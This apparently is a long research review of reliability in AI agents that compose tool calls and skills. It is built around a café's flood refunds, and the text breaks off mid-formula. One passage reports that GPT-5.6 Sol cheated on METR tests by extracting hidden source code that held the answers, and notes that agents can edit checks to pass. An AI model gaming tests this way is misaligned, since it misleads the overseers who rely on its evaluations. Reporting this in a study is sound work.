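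In the café example, calls could succeed 99% of the time on average even if one skill nearly always fails. If the assistant consistently misreads the company's rule on tips, `sales_report` will give the wrong figure on every attempt, and improving the other 83 calls won't help the insurer.

### Do agents fail more or less as a task goes on?

A long sequence would be less worrying if agents became less likely to fail as they went along. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that they do and dropped his earlier hypothesis. He relied on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted this curve to METR's data:

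S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this evidence can't settle the question. The same curve can arise if some tasks are harder than others, even when the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. An agent that gets past the first hour of a long task has probably been given an easier one, so the average failure rate falls even if no task becomes safer.

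Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If each task has its own constant failure rate, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is four times as long. The horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, that corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which would mean that the failure rate rises within a task.

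One possible reason is that early errors cause later ones. Another is that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. METR's data can't distinguish between the two. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, Zhao's main test rejected a constant or falling failure rate. But in the newer data, no leading model showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao also lists several assumptions that the data can't verify, so the direction of the change remains open. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports from 23,392 test episodes that reliability falls more than proportionally as tasks become more complex, but its measure of complexity mixes length with subject matter.

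The choice of curve matters most at very high success rates, which a payments company needs. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's, and that the data don't favour either curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### What the newest figures add

The 50% horizon has grown quickly but has become much harder to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is so wide because the model can already do nearly all of the test tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

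Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Cheating also affects the check-and-retry calculation, because an agent that can read or edit a check may pass it without doing the work.

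OpenAI's figures for its own research work offer a more recent test of Ord's rule. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents did considerably better on the longer tasks than the 21% (46% squared) that a constant failure rate would predict. Success ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the figures reflect both the agents' ability and the staff's judgement about what to delegate.

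None of this gives a time horizon for the flood request. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that reasoning, the 40 refunds are one very short task done 40 times, and pⁿ is a better guide to them than a time horizon. A horizon is more useful for the parts that depend on each other, such as working out when to run the sales report. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear instructions, which the café owner's message may not have.

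### Running the same request several times

Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds in a single run. To measure consistency, researchers use pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) credits the measure to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench and contrasts it with the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. A high pass@k is useful to a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep the one that passes the tests. It is less useful to a payments company, which can't issue the same refund eight times and keep the best attempt.

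If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that succeeds in six runs out of eight has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, because 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes. Its pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

*Beyond pass@1* reports that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on τ-bench's shop tasks but completed only 25% of the tasks in all eight runs. The model is now obsolete, but its results show how to interpret the measure. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

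Comparing an agent's single-run success rate with its pass^k can therefore help a developer choose a remedy. If an agent succeeds in 60% of runs and its pass^8 is also close to 60%, it fails the same tasks every time, so retrying won't help and the developer needs to fix a skill or add a missing one. If its pass^8 is close to zero, its failures are mostly random, and checking results and retrying could remove many of them.

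Averages can also hide how rarely an agent does well on a full task. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents problems from AI research. An agent occasionally produced strong results, but it beat the method it was given to start from in only one of 15 full runs.

Inconsistency between an agent's runs can give some warning of failure even when nobody knows the right answer. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran six models on 19 tasks and collected 1,140 traces. When an agent's runs had a similar structure, using much the same tools in much the same order, 90.2% of the results were correct, compared with 61.2% when the structure varied. Differences in the inputs to each call showed no clear link with success.

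Easy tasks probably explain part of this, since they tend to produce both consistent runs and correct results. An agent can also be consistently wrong. But the test takes little compute, because the harness could request five plans for the flood before the assistant makes any calls. If three put `sales_report` first and two put it last, the order needs checking. The finding about inputs is less reassuring for payments, because changing the amount of a refund does harm that rewording a message does not.

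### When every call works and the result is still wrong

The pⁿ formula covers steps that fail, but a composed sequence can give a wrong result even when every step succeeds. For example, if the assistant runs `sales_report` after the refunds, no call returns an error, but the insurer could get a figure that is £1,800 too low (40 bookings at an average of £45).

The assistant can also misunderstand the output of a skill that worked correctly. Suppose `find_bookings` returns at most 25 records at a time, with a marker if there are more. An assistant that overlooks the marker will correctly refund and message only the first 25 customers, then tell the owner it has finished. Or suppose `refund` returns "accepted" when the bank has received the request but not yet paid. A message that says "we have refunded your booking" would be premature.

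Checks on individual calls miss all of these errors, but a check on the whole result is more likely to catch them. The harness could compare the number of refunds with the number of bookings in the calendar, or the total refunded with the total customers had paid. It has to get the expected figures from somewhere other than the call it is checking, because counting the records that `find_bookings` returned would give 25 again. Someone also has to think of the right comparison, which is harder for a request that nobody planned for than for a fixed workflow.

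### Skills with conflicting instructions

People usually write skills separately and can't foresee which ones an agent will load together. The instructions for `refund` might tell the agent to wait until a payment clears before contacting the customer, while those for `message_customer` tell it to report any change to a booking immediately. Each rule makes sense alone, but an agent that loads both has to break one of them.

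Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, distinguish three ways in which skills interact badly:

- A hard conflict requires incompatible actions at the same point, like the two rules about when to contact the customer.
- A soft conflict sets priorities against each other, such as concise code and extensive explanatory comments.
- Redundancy repeats the same requirement in different words and leaves the agent with more to read and follow.

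Some apparent conflicts between skills disappear when the agent knows when each rule applies. In Huang and colleagues' example, one spreadsheet skill recommends openpyxl, an add-on library for the programming language Python, for editing formulas and formatting. Another skill tells the agent to audit workbooks using only Python's standard library. An agent can follow both by using openpyxl for editing and the standard library for auditing. Merging the skills without keeping that distinction creates a contradiction that was in neither original.

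SkillFusion merges skills before the agent needs them, in three stages:

1. A language model splits each skill into single rules and records a type and a scope for each. The type is format, behaviour, tool, priority or style, and the scope says when the rule applies.
2. The system selects pairs of rules from different skills that have the same type and overlapping scopes. It also reconsiders other pairs if the type or scope is uncertain, if a rule applies everywhere or if the wording is very similar. A model then labels each pair as a hard conflict, a soft conflict, redundant or compatible, and a second model challenges labels given with low confidence.
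3. Another model writes the merged skill. For a hard conflict, it states when to follow each rule or which one takes priority. For a soft conflict, it looks for a more specific rule that satisfies both. For redundant rules, it keeps the more specific one.

Huang and colleagues measured the harm conflicts cause by giving a model artificial skills containing each kind of problem and having it write short programs. The table shows the average success rate over 20 runs of 164 tasks.

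| Skills in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One skill | 82.3% |
| Skills with soft conflicts | 77.6% |
| Skills with redundant rules | 75.8% |
| Skills with hard conflicts | 71.6% |
| Skills with all three problems | 63.1% |

Redundancy did more harm than soft conflicts, so shortening a set of skills can be worthwhile even if none of their rules conflict. The harm also grew with the number of rules. When four skills contained 20 rules in total, the model solved 70.6% of tasks with the original skills and 82.5% with the merged version. With 140 rules, it solved 27.9% with the original skills and 70.8% with the merged version.

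The researchers also tested SkillFusion on real public skills, five for each of three benchmarks: editing spreadsheets, using websites and repairing software. They compared it with a simpler method in which a language model rewrites the skills into one, criticises the result and revises it. SkillFusion's success rate was 4.8 points higher on spreadsheets, 4.0 on websites and 3.8 on software. On spreadsheets, simply joining the five skills did worse than using no skills.

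Looking for more conflicts did not always help. When the system compared every pair of rules, it found 55 of 60 real conflicts in a human-labelled sample, five more than with its usual selection of pairs. But it also raised 24 false alarms instead of nine, and success on the spreadsheet tasks fell from 48.8% to 45.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the system altered useful rules to resolve conflicts that didn't exist.

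The gains over rewriting are unlikely to come from chance variation between runs, because all three confidence intervals exclude zero. However, the comparison covers only three sets of skills, and the intervals don't show how much the gain would vary with other sets. On the software tasks, using whichever single skill turned out best for each task beat the merged version. No agent could make that choice in advance, but the result suggests that loading fewer skills is sometimes better than reconciling many.

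Rare requests are also difficult because SkillFusion prepares a merged skill for a set that somebody has already chosen. A library of 50 skills contains almost 16 million possible sets of six, too many to merge in advance, but only 1,225 pairs. The payments company could check each pair once, record the conflicts and have the harness add the relevant decisions when the assistant loads its six skills. Huang and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would miss any problem that appears only with three skills together.

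### When refund 31 of 40 fails

Suppose the assistant has made 30 refunds and the next call returns an error. If the bank rejected the refund because the customer's account is closed, no money has moved. The assistant can hold back that customer's message, continue with the remaining nine refunds and tell the owner. A timeout is harder to handle, because the bank may have paid the customer without the confirmation reaching the harness.

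Retrying a call is safe only if repeating it has the same effect as making it once, a property programmers call idempotence. The usual method is to attach a unique key to each refund, such as the request number followed by the booking number. If the payment system has already handled that key, it returns the original confirmation and doesn't pay again. The harness should create the key, because if the model makes up a new one for the second attempt, the system could pay the refund twice.

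Keys also protect customers from faulty checks. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of successful refunds and the assistant repeats them, a third of its runs will pay at least one customer twice. With keys, a wrong rejection causes only an extra call.

A checkpoint is a saved record of progress. If the assistant's program crashes after 30 refunds of £45, the harness can resume from the thirty-first, whereas rerunning the whole program without keys would pay out another £1,350. Keys are still needed with checkpoints, because the program might crash after the bank has paid but before the harness has recorded the payment. Checkpoints also take time and storage, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends saving only what has changed since the last checkpoint.

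Sometimes the completed steps were wrong. The assistant might discover at refund 31 that it has been refunding last week's bookings. It then needs compensating actions, which are new operations that undo the effects of earlier ones. The idea comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed "sagas", which break a long transaction into smaller ones and pair each with an action that reverses it. *Accompanist* (2026), a system for writing distributed software, gives the example of a purchase in which one service reserves the product and another takes the payment. If the payment fails, the first service cancels the reservation. The system either completes every step or reverses the ones it completed.

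If this rule applied to the whole flood request, one customer's closed account would make the assistant take money back from 30 others. It makes more sense to handle each customer separately, sending the refund and then the message, so that a failure affects only one person. The designer of a fixed workflow can decide in advance which steps to group together, but an agent that composes a sequence has to work this out along with the steps.

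Some actions also can't be fully undone. The *Five-Plane* architecture requires an inverse for every outside action taken since the checkpoint. `refund` might have one, if the company can charge the customer again. A message doesn't, because the customer will still have read it even if a correction follows. So the assistant should leave the actions it can't undo until last. It could make all 40 refunds and compare the total with what customers had paid before sending the messages and emailing the insurer. Customers would hear a few minutes later, but the assistant could fix a mistake in the refunds before writing to them.

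Researchers disagree about how much of the recovery to leave to the model. *SagaLLM* (2025) stores the inputs, outputs and reasoning of each step and uses them to reverse either a single failed operation or a whole workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the inputs for the calls that undo earlier steps, and the model can invent them. It adds that retries complicate the model's context and make further mistakes more likely. The objection to relying on the model for inputs is persuasive for payments, because the harness already has the exact amount and confirmation number of every refund and the model doesn't need to reconstruct them.

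### Evidence for the remedies

The best evidence concerns the information an agent has when it acts. SkillFusion's merged skills and Rai's descriptions of what each tool returns both raised success rates. Both methods prevent errors, so they also help with actions that can't be undone.

Letting an agent see the results of its calls also has a measured benefit, but in *Prefix Executability* agents recovered mostly from errors that the software reported. The harder case is when a call succeeds but does the wrong thing. The 84% calculated above for that case depends on an assumed check, so it is not a forecast.

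Databases and payment systems have long relied on keys, checkpoints and compensating actions, but that record doesn't show how well agents use them. *Robust Agent Compensation* calls for benchmarks of failure recovery, and the payments company could run a small one in dummy accounts. It could make refund 31 fail in several ways, including a rejection, a timeout after payment and a crash, and run the flood request 50 times with each failure. The company should count duplicate refunds, missing refunds and false messages separately, because one safeguard may not prevent all three. For example, asking the owner to approve the total beforehand would not prevent a duplicate caused by a timeout.

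## How does the library change as agents use it?

After the payments assistant has handled the flood, its trace contains working steps for refunding every booking in a period, and the library has no skill for this. Other owners will need the same steps after a burst pipe or a power cut. The assistant could save the steps as a new skill. If it doesn't, and the harness discards the trace, the next agent has to work them out again and may get them wrong.

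### From one run to a reusable skill

This idea goes back to Voyager, the Minecraft agent from 2023. GPT-4 wrote a short program for a goal such as making a pickaxe, ran it in the game and revised it after reading the errors and the game's response. A second call to GPT-4 judged whether the program had met the goal. If it had, the system stored the program under an embedding of its description, and later programs could find it and call it. When the researchers removed the library, the agent's progress levelled off later in its runs. GPT-4 is long obsolete, so this result is mainly of historical interest, but many later systems follow much the same steps:

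1. The agent completes a request with the skills it has, and the harness keeps the trace.
2. A model picks out a part that could be useful again and generalises it by turning fixed values, such as this week's dates, into parameters.
3. The harness tests the result on other inputs.
4. The model writes a name and a description, which later searches will rely on.
5. The harness stores the skill.
6. When a similar request arrives, a search finds the skill, and the agent calls it with new values.

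For the café, the saved skill might look like this:

```python
def refund_bookings(start, end):
    """Refund all bookings between two dates.
    Holds back any booking that has a note."""
    refunded, failed, held = [], [], []
    for b in find_bookings(start, end):
        if b["note"]:
            held.append(b)
        elif refund(b["number"], b["amount"]):
            refunded.append(b)
        else:
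            failed.append(b)
    return refunded, failed, held
```

Replacing Monday and Sunday with `start` and `end` is easy. Exceptions are harder to generalise, because the trace shows only what the agent did for this café, and whoever generalises it has to work out why. In the original run, the model read a note about a cash repayment and left that customer out. A careless generalisation would either drop the exception, so that some future customer is paid twice, or keep it as a rule to skip that one booking number. The version above holds back every booking with a note so that the agent can read the notes first.

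The skill also leaves out the messages, the supplier and the insurer, because few owners will need that exact combination again. Many will need to refund a period's bookings, and the agent can check the total before it writes to anyone.

### Does saving skills help?

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 126 tasks with repeated parts, such as analysing five code repositories in the same way. Agents worked either with basic tools alone or with the added ability to save sequences of tool calls as programs and run them again. The table shows the results for all eight models. The token figures cover only tasks that a model solved both ways.

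| Model | Solved with basic tools | Solved with saved skills | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 119 | 121 | −71% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 117 | 119 | −11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 109 | 114 | −79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 108 | 116 | −54% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91 | 108 | −39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 101 | −30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76 | 87 | −49% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 55 | 56 | −42% |

Every model solved at least one more task, and most used far fewer tokens. But a program can save tokens even if it runs only once, so reuse can't account for all the savings. Agents ran each saved skill 3.2 to 4.8 times on average, and each task had three to five items to process, so much of the reuse may have happened within individual tasks.

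A separate test gives better evidence of reuse between tasks. Chen and colleagues gave agents skills saved from easy tasks and had them attempt the 21 hardest tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 19, up from 16 without the skills, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 21, up from 20. But the hard tasks were larger versions of the easy ones, so the test resembled refunding 400 bookings instead of 40 more than handling a new kind of request.

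Skills can also call other saved skills, but when Chen and colleagues allowed this, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79% and its token use more than doubled. In one failure, a basic skill returned blank fields for a rare dog breed. The skill that used its output crashed, and so did the skill that called that one. An early mistake in `refund_bookings` could similarly spread to every later skill that calls it.

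Results also depended on which model wrote the skills. On eight hard tasks, four models succeeded every time with skills written by Claude and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With skills written by MiniMax, the change in token use ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase. Eight tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests having a strong model write the skills even if a cheaper one will run them.

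### Saving skills or keeping the history

An agent could also learn from earlier tasks without writing any skills, if the harness kept its earlier work in the prompt. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 100 linked tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The tasks get harder and often need abilities the agent practised in earlier ones. After each task, the agent gets feedback from the evaluator and can create or revise skills.

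In 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, agents that worked through the tasks in order while maintaining skills scored higher than agents that started afresh each time. For two models and three fields, Guan and colleagues also tested agents that kept their earlier work and feedback in the prompt but maintained no skills.

| Model and field | Starting afresh | Earlier work in the prompt | Maintaining skills |
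|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.435 | 0.482 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.379 | 0.655 | 0.614 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.595 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, finance | 0.414 | 0.398 | 0.442 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.465 | 0.569 | 0.568 |

On average, agents did no better with skills than with their earlier work in the prompt. Skills helped more on some tasks that needed a precise answer. In law, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.975 on exact answers with skills and 0.900 with earlier work in the prompt. On open-ended healthcare questions, it scored 0.521 with skills and 0.596 without them. Both methods raised its score on exact healthcare answers from 0.321 to 0.857, which may be partly because it learned what format the evaluator accepts.

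*SkillCraft* looks more favourable to saved skills for several reasons. Its tasks repeat the same tool calls, which a program can capture almost completely, whereas a legal argument has no such sequence. Its largest gains were in token use, while Guan and colleagues compared scores. It also didn't test agents that kept earlier tasks in the prompt, so it can't show whether agents would have learned as much that way. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) likewise found that learned skills helped most on tasks with clear, repeatable procedures and could hurt on open-ended ones. Even the best method closed only about 45% of the gap between having no skills and having human-written ones.

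The payments company can't practically keep the full history in the prompt. Its assistant serves many businesses, and one café's trace contains customers' names and payments that another café's agent shouldn't see. `refund_bookings` contains the procedure without that data. The full history would also soon outgrow the prompt. Searching it for relevant runs might help, but the *ContinualSkillBench* team said in a Hugging Face discussion of the paper that searching did worse in preliminary tests than keeping the whole history.

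Guan and colleagues' agents also got feedback from an evaluator after every task, but the café owner may say only "thanks" and learn from the insurer weeks later that the sales figure was wrong.

### Writing a skill for one request

An agent can write a skill when a request arrives and throw it away afterwards, instead of saving a general skill in advance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this in *Skills on the Fly*. The system searches a pool of past runs for the three most similar to the new task. A model reads those runs alongside the task and writes a temporary skill, which a second model then uses to carry out the task.

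In the main experiments, GPT-5.5 wrote the temporary skills and GPT-5.4-mini carried out the tasks. The table shows GPT-5.4-mini's success rates on household chores (ALFWorld), spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), programming (BigCodeBench) and online shopping (WebShop).

| What the agent had | Household | Spreadsheets | Programming | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past runs or skill (ReAct) | 68.6% | 41.8% | 50.3% | 27.2% |
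| Similar past runs in the prompt | 83.6% | 42.2% | 49.7% | 32.4% |
| A skill written from the task alone | 79.5% | 46.0% | 59.1% | 33.6% |
| A skill written from random past runs | 90.9% | 56.0% | 60.2% | 35.0% |
| A skill written from similar past runs | 93.6% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 38.4% |

GPT-5.5 may just have passed its own ability on to a weaker model. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the skills as well, the gains were much smaller, and on household chores it scored 81.4%, below the result with raw past runs. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated three of the tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every role. The best set-up raised success from 67.9% to 95.0% on household chores, from 45.5% to 63.5% on spreadsheets and from 47.7% to 65.4% on programming. So temporary skills can help even when a stronger model doesn't write them, but these results used 7 to 17 times as many tokens as a direct attempt.

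The row for random runs is the most informative about rare requests. These runs came from the same benchmark as the task, and on household chores and spreadsheets they provided most of the benefit of having past runs. This suggests that the writer mainly needed to learn how that kind of task works, for example that the household agent can carry only one object at a time. Wang and colleagues also tuned the instructions for writing skills separately for each benchmark, using its training tasks. When the first café reports a flood, there are no past runs of that kind and no training tasks, so the closest row may be the one for the skill written from the task alone, although the instructions for writing that skill had also been tuned.

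*SkillComposer*, the system that trained a small model to write customer-service skills, can work from a single run. It has three operations:

- **Create** turns the trace of one task into a skill.
- **Merge** combines two skills into a more general one if the average similarity of their names, descriptions and instructions is above a threshold.
- **Improve** revises a skill after the agent has used it on a task.

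If one agent saves `refund_flood_week` and another saves `refund_power_cut_day`, merging them could produce `refund_bookings`. In a test on τ²-Bench, adding merging raised a library's score from 73.8 to 77.5, but also improving the skills lowered it slightly to 76.9. A skill that fits one task more closely can be less useful for others. However, the paper's main results give 81.0 for what seems to be the same set-up, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

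*SkillComposer* can also improve a skill while working on a single request, by attempting the task, revising the skill and trying again. The paper reports the score of the best round, but a user couldn't tell which round was best without knowing the right answer. The method also requires that the agent can start over, which is possible with a programming puzzle but not with the café's refunds.

### How libraries decay

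By next winter, three agents that didn't find each other's work might have saved `refund_bookings`, `refund_period` and `bulk_refund` to the payments library. The skills' similar descriptions would make it harder for a model to choose between them. The payments team may also have changed `refund` to require a reason for every payment, and none of the three skills supplies one.

An agent that calls `refund_bookings` will then get an error, read it, add the reason and finish the job. The owner is satisfied, but the saved skill is still broken, and the next agent will get the same error. When agents fix each failure only for the task at hand, a defect can remain for months while every request seems to go well.

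In *SkillOps*, Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) call such defects skill technical debt, after the programmers' term for shortcuts that cause extra work later. Their system maintains the library between requests. It first describes each skill by what must be true before it runs, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it is known to fail. It then links skills that depend on each other, fit together, duplicate each other or reach the same goal in different ways.

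Each skill gets five scores between 0 and 1, which SkillOps weights equally. With weights of one fifth, a skill's health is:

health = [U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)] / 5

U is the share of recent tasks that used the skill successfully, R measures duplication, C is the share of the skill's dependencies whose types match, and F is its failure rate. G is 1 if the skill has no check on its result and 0 if it has one. Suppose `refund_bookings` has no duplicates, all its types match, 1% of tasks use it and it fails 10% of the time. Without a check, its health is 0.58. Adding a check raises it to 0.78.

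SkillOps then merges duplicates, repairs failing skills, adds missing checks and inserts converters where one skill's output doesn't fit the next skill's input. It retires a little-used skill only if the library contains a duplicate. That condition matters for rare requests, because a skill for floods may go unused for a year and still be the only one that works.

Because the released version relies mostly on simple rules, one pass over 2,000 skills cost only about a quarter of a cent. But it recognises duplicates by identical text, so it would miss `bulk_refund` if that skill did the same job with different code. It repairs skills by restoring missing files from a matching copy, so it wouldn't add the new reason to any of the three refund skills.

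Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on 185 household tasks from ALFWorld, using the older GPT-4o-mini for the methods that needed a language model. They counted a plan as correct only if it exactly matched the annotated sequence of actions. With 200 skills, SkillOps got 79.5% of the tasks right. The best alternative, a language model that ranked the skills and planned with them, got 70.6%. However, the SkillOps agent also has its own planner and received the correct inputs for each task. When the rival planner also received these inputs in a separate test, it got 79.5% too. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the rival had these inputs in the main comparison.

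The same problem affects the most striking result. With 2,000 skills, many of them deliberately damaged copies, SkillOps led by 31 points when it alone had the correct inputs and by 3.4 points when every method had them.

Giving the maintained library to other agents tests maintenance itself more fairly. With 200 skills, success rose by 2.9 points for an agent that combined keyword and embedding search, by 0.5 to 2.5 points for five others, and not at all for ReAct. That library contained only curated skills, so there may have been little to fix. Because the measured benefit is small, the stronger reasons for maintenance are that it takes few resources and that the defects it targets are plausible.

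### Who should admit a new skill?

*They Are Not Static*, Yubo Li's survey of 94 papers on changing skill libraries, concludes that how skills are admitted and repaired matters more than how many there are. Guan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. GPT-4o, the weakest of their three models, accumulated more skills than the stronger ones but reused them less often.

*SkillCraft* checks skills automatically. The harness rejects code with invalid syntax, reports errors that occur when a skill runs, and rejects a skill if more than half of its output fields are "Unknown", "None" or 0. These checks help catch broken programs, but a version of `refund_bookings` that ignores notes and pays some customers twice would still pass, because its output looks complete. The checks could also reject a correct sales report for days the café was closed, since most of its figures would be zero.

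The agent that wrote a skill shouldn't be the only judge of it either. If it misunderstood the note about the cash repayment, it will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding. For `refund_bookings`, the payments company could run tests in a dummy account that the agent hasn't seen:

- a period with no bookings, and one with more than `find_bookings` returns at a time
- a booking that someone has already refunded, and one with a note
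- a payment that fails halfway through the list
- the same call twice, to check that nobody gets two refunds

As with other checks on a whole result, the expected total should not come from the skill itself. The company should also check that agents do better with the skill than without it. *SkillComposer* uses a similar rule to select its training examples, keeping a new skill only if it clearly raises the success rate. For a merged skill, it measures the change on the tasks behind both original skills. It would make sense for the company to do the same before adding a merged skill to the library, because a merger can help with one kind of request and harm another.

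A harness could reasonably admit a skill that only reads data once it passes such tests. If a skill moves money, as `refund_bookings` does, the people responsible for `refund` should approve its code and a limit on how much a single call can pay out. Because `refund_bookings` turns 40 separate decisions into one, a mistyped start date could refund a whole year of bookings. The tests should run again whenever someone changes `refund` or `find_bookings`, so that the company finds a broken skill before another café needs it.

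## When does a fixed workflow do better?

Once the payments company has tested and approved `refund_bookings`, the refund part of the flood request runs the same way every time. The company could also write a fixed workflow for the whole job of closing a business for a week, so the assistant would not have to decide the order of the steps. Whether that is worth the money depends on how often such requests come and how much better a workflow would handle them.

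### A comparison with the same tools

In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They built a set of tools for each of 19 tasks, then compared a hand-written Python program that called the tools in a fixed order with a ReAct loop, in which the model chose each call. Both used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model that newer versions have since replaced. Many of the tools were "pseudo-tools", which call the model again and give it only one narrow job and the text needed for it. One such job was picking out the clinical values in a patient's notes.

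The table gives the share of correct results on six of the tasks and the average for all 19. It also includes results for an agent that wrote a new program for each request with the same tools, and for a single model call without tools.

| Task | Fixed workflow | Step-by-step loop | New program per request | One call, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports (FinQA) | 75% | 32% | 18% | 62% |
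| Income tax | 50% | 15% | 43% | 11% |
| Medical records | 87% | 69% | 49% | 0% |
| Shop customer service (τ-bench retail) | 52% | 56% | 15% | 11% |
| Working out dates | 84% | 93% | 82% | 52% |
| Looking up facts in a small table | 63% | 72% | 25% | 93% |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64% | 56% | 49% | 47% |
| Model cost per 100 requests | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.90 | $0.44 |

The workflow scored higher than the loop on 12 tasks and lower on 7, and it cost less on all 19. The workflow led by more than 5 percentage points on 9 tasks, and the loop led by that much on 3.

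FinQA has the largest gap. The loop answered only 32% of the questions correctly, although the model got 62% right without tools. Kumar and colleagues report that tool calls in the loops often failed because of errors in syntax or meaning.

On τ-bench retail, the loop did slightly better. A customer may correct a detail or add a request halfway through a conversation, which should suit an agent that decides what to do after each message. But the loop's lead was only about two conversations out of 54.

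Without FinQA and the tax task, the workflow's average lead falls from eight points to four. The loops also got less preparation, since Kumar and colleagues developed the workflows on practice examples but gave the loops a default prompt generated from the task description. In separate runs, their harness failed to recognise DeepSeek-V3.1's tool calls, and every loop with that model scored zero. The loops in the main comparison scored far above zero, so this fault can't have affected all of them, but the software around the model may still explain some of their deficit.

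Some of the workflow's advantage also comes from having the procedure built in, and an agent can be given the procedure in other ways. When Kumar and colleagues wrote better prompts for the single model call and let the model think first, its average rose from 47% to 56%, the same as the loop's. They attribute much of this gain to instructions that suggested steps to follow, which is what a skill contains. A loop with a well-written skill might close part of the gap, but the comparison didn't include one.

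Writing a new program for each request did worse here than in the newer experiments by Patel and colleagues and by Rai. The older model may be one reason. The pseudo-tools may be another, because a program has to use their output without the model reading it first.

The comparison is less informative for rare requests. Each benchmark repeats one type of task, such as calculating baggage fees or finding a time for a meeting, and all but one came with development examples, usually 50 to 100. The payments company could test a refund workflow on that many past refunds, but it has had too few floods to test a flood workflow the same way. If nobody has built a workflow for a request, the owner can either use an agent that succeeds 56% of the time or do the work by hand.

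### What companies have deployed

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that companies mostly use fixed steps as well. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilots. They also surveyed practitioners and analysed the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use.

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a structured workflow. One agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks, but it decides how to carry out each step. Only one case allowed unrestricted exploration, and that agent worked in a sandbox where automated tests checked its changes before they reached the live system.

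Of the 60 survey respondents who answered the question, 68% reported systems that ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% reported fewer than five. This is weaker evidence for fixed workflows than the interviews, because a ReAct loop limited to eight calls also counts toward the 68%, even if it chose every call itself.

The teams said they gave up some capability to keep their agents reliable and controllable. Their choice shows which design they trust, but not which performs best. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark for their agent, so many would have had trouble measuring whether a freer agent did better.

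The sample is also far from random. Pan and colleagues started with companies in their own professional network. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and some companies couldn't take part because of their own policies. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviews ended in November 2025, before the release of most of the models that companies now use.

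Newer usage data can't show whether practice has changed. Most runs in the platform logs that Zheng and colleagues published in 2026 were also short, but a short run may follow either a fixed workflow or a sequence the agent put together for that request.

### When a workflow pays for itself

Suppose the payments company can build a workflow for $1,000, and each failed request costs it $5 in staff time. The number of requests it takes to earn back the building cost is:

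N = B / [L × (w − a) + (m − v)]

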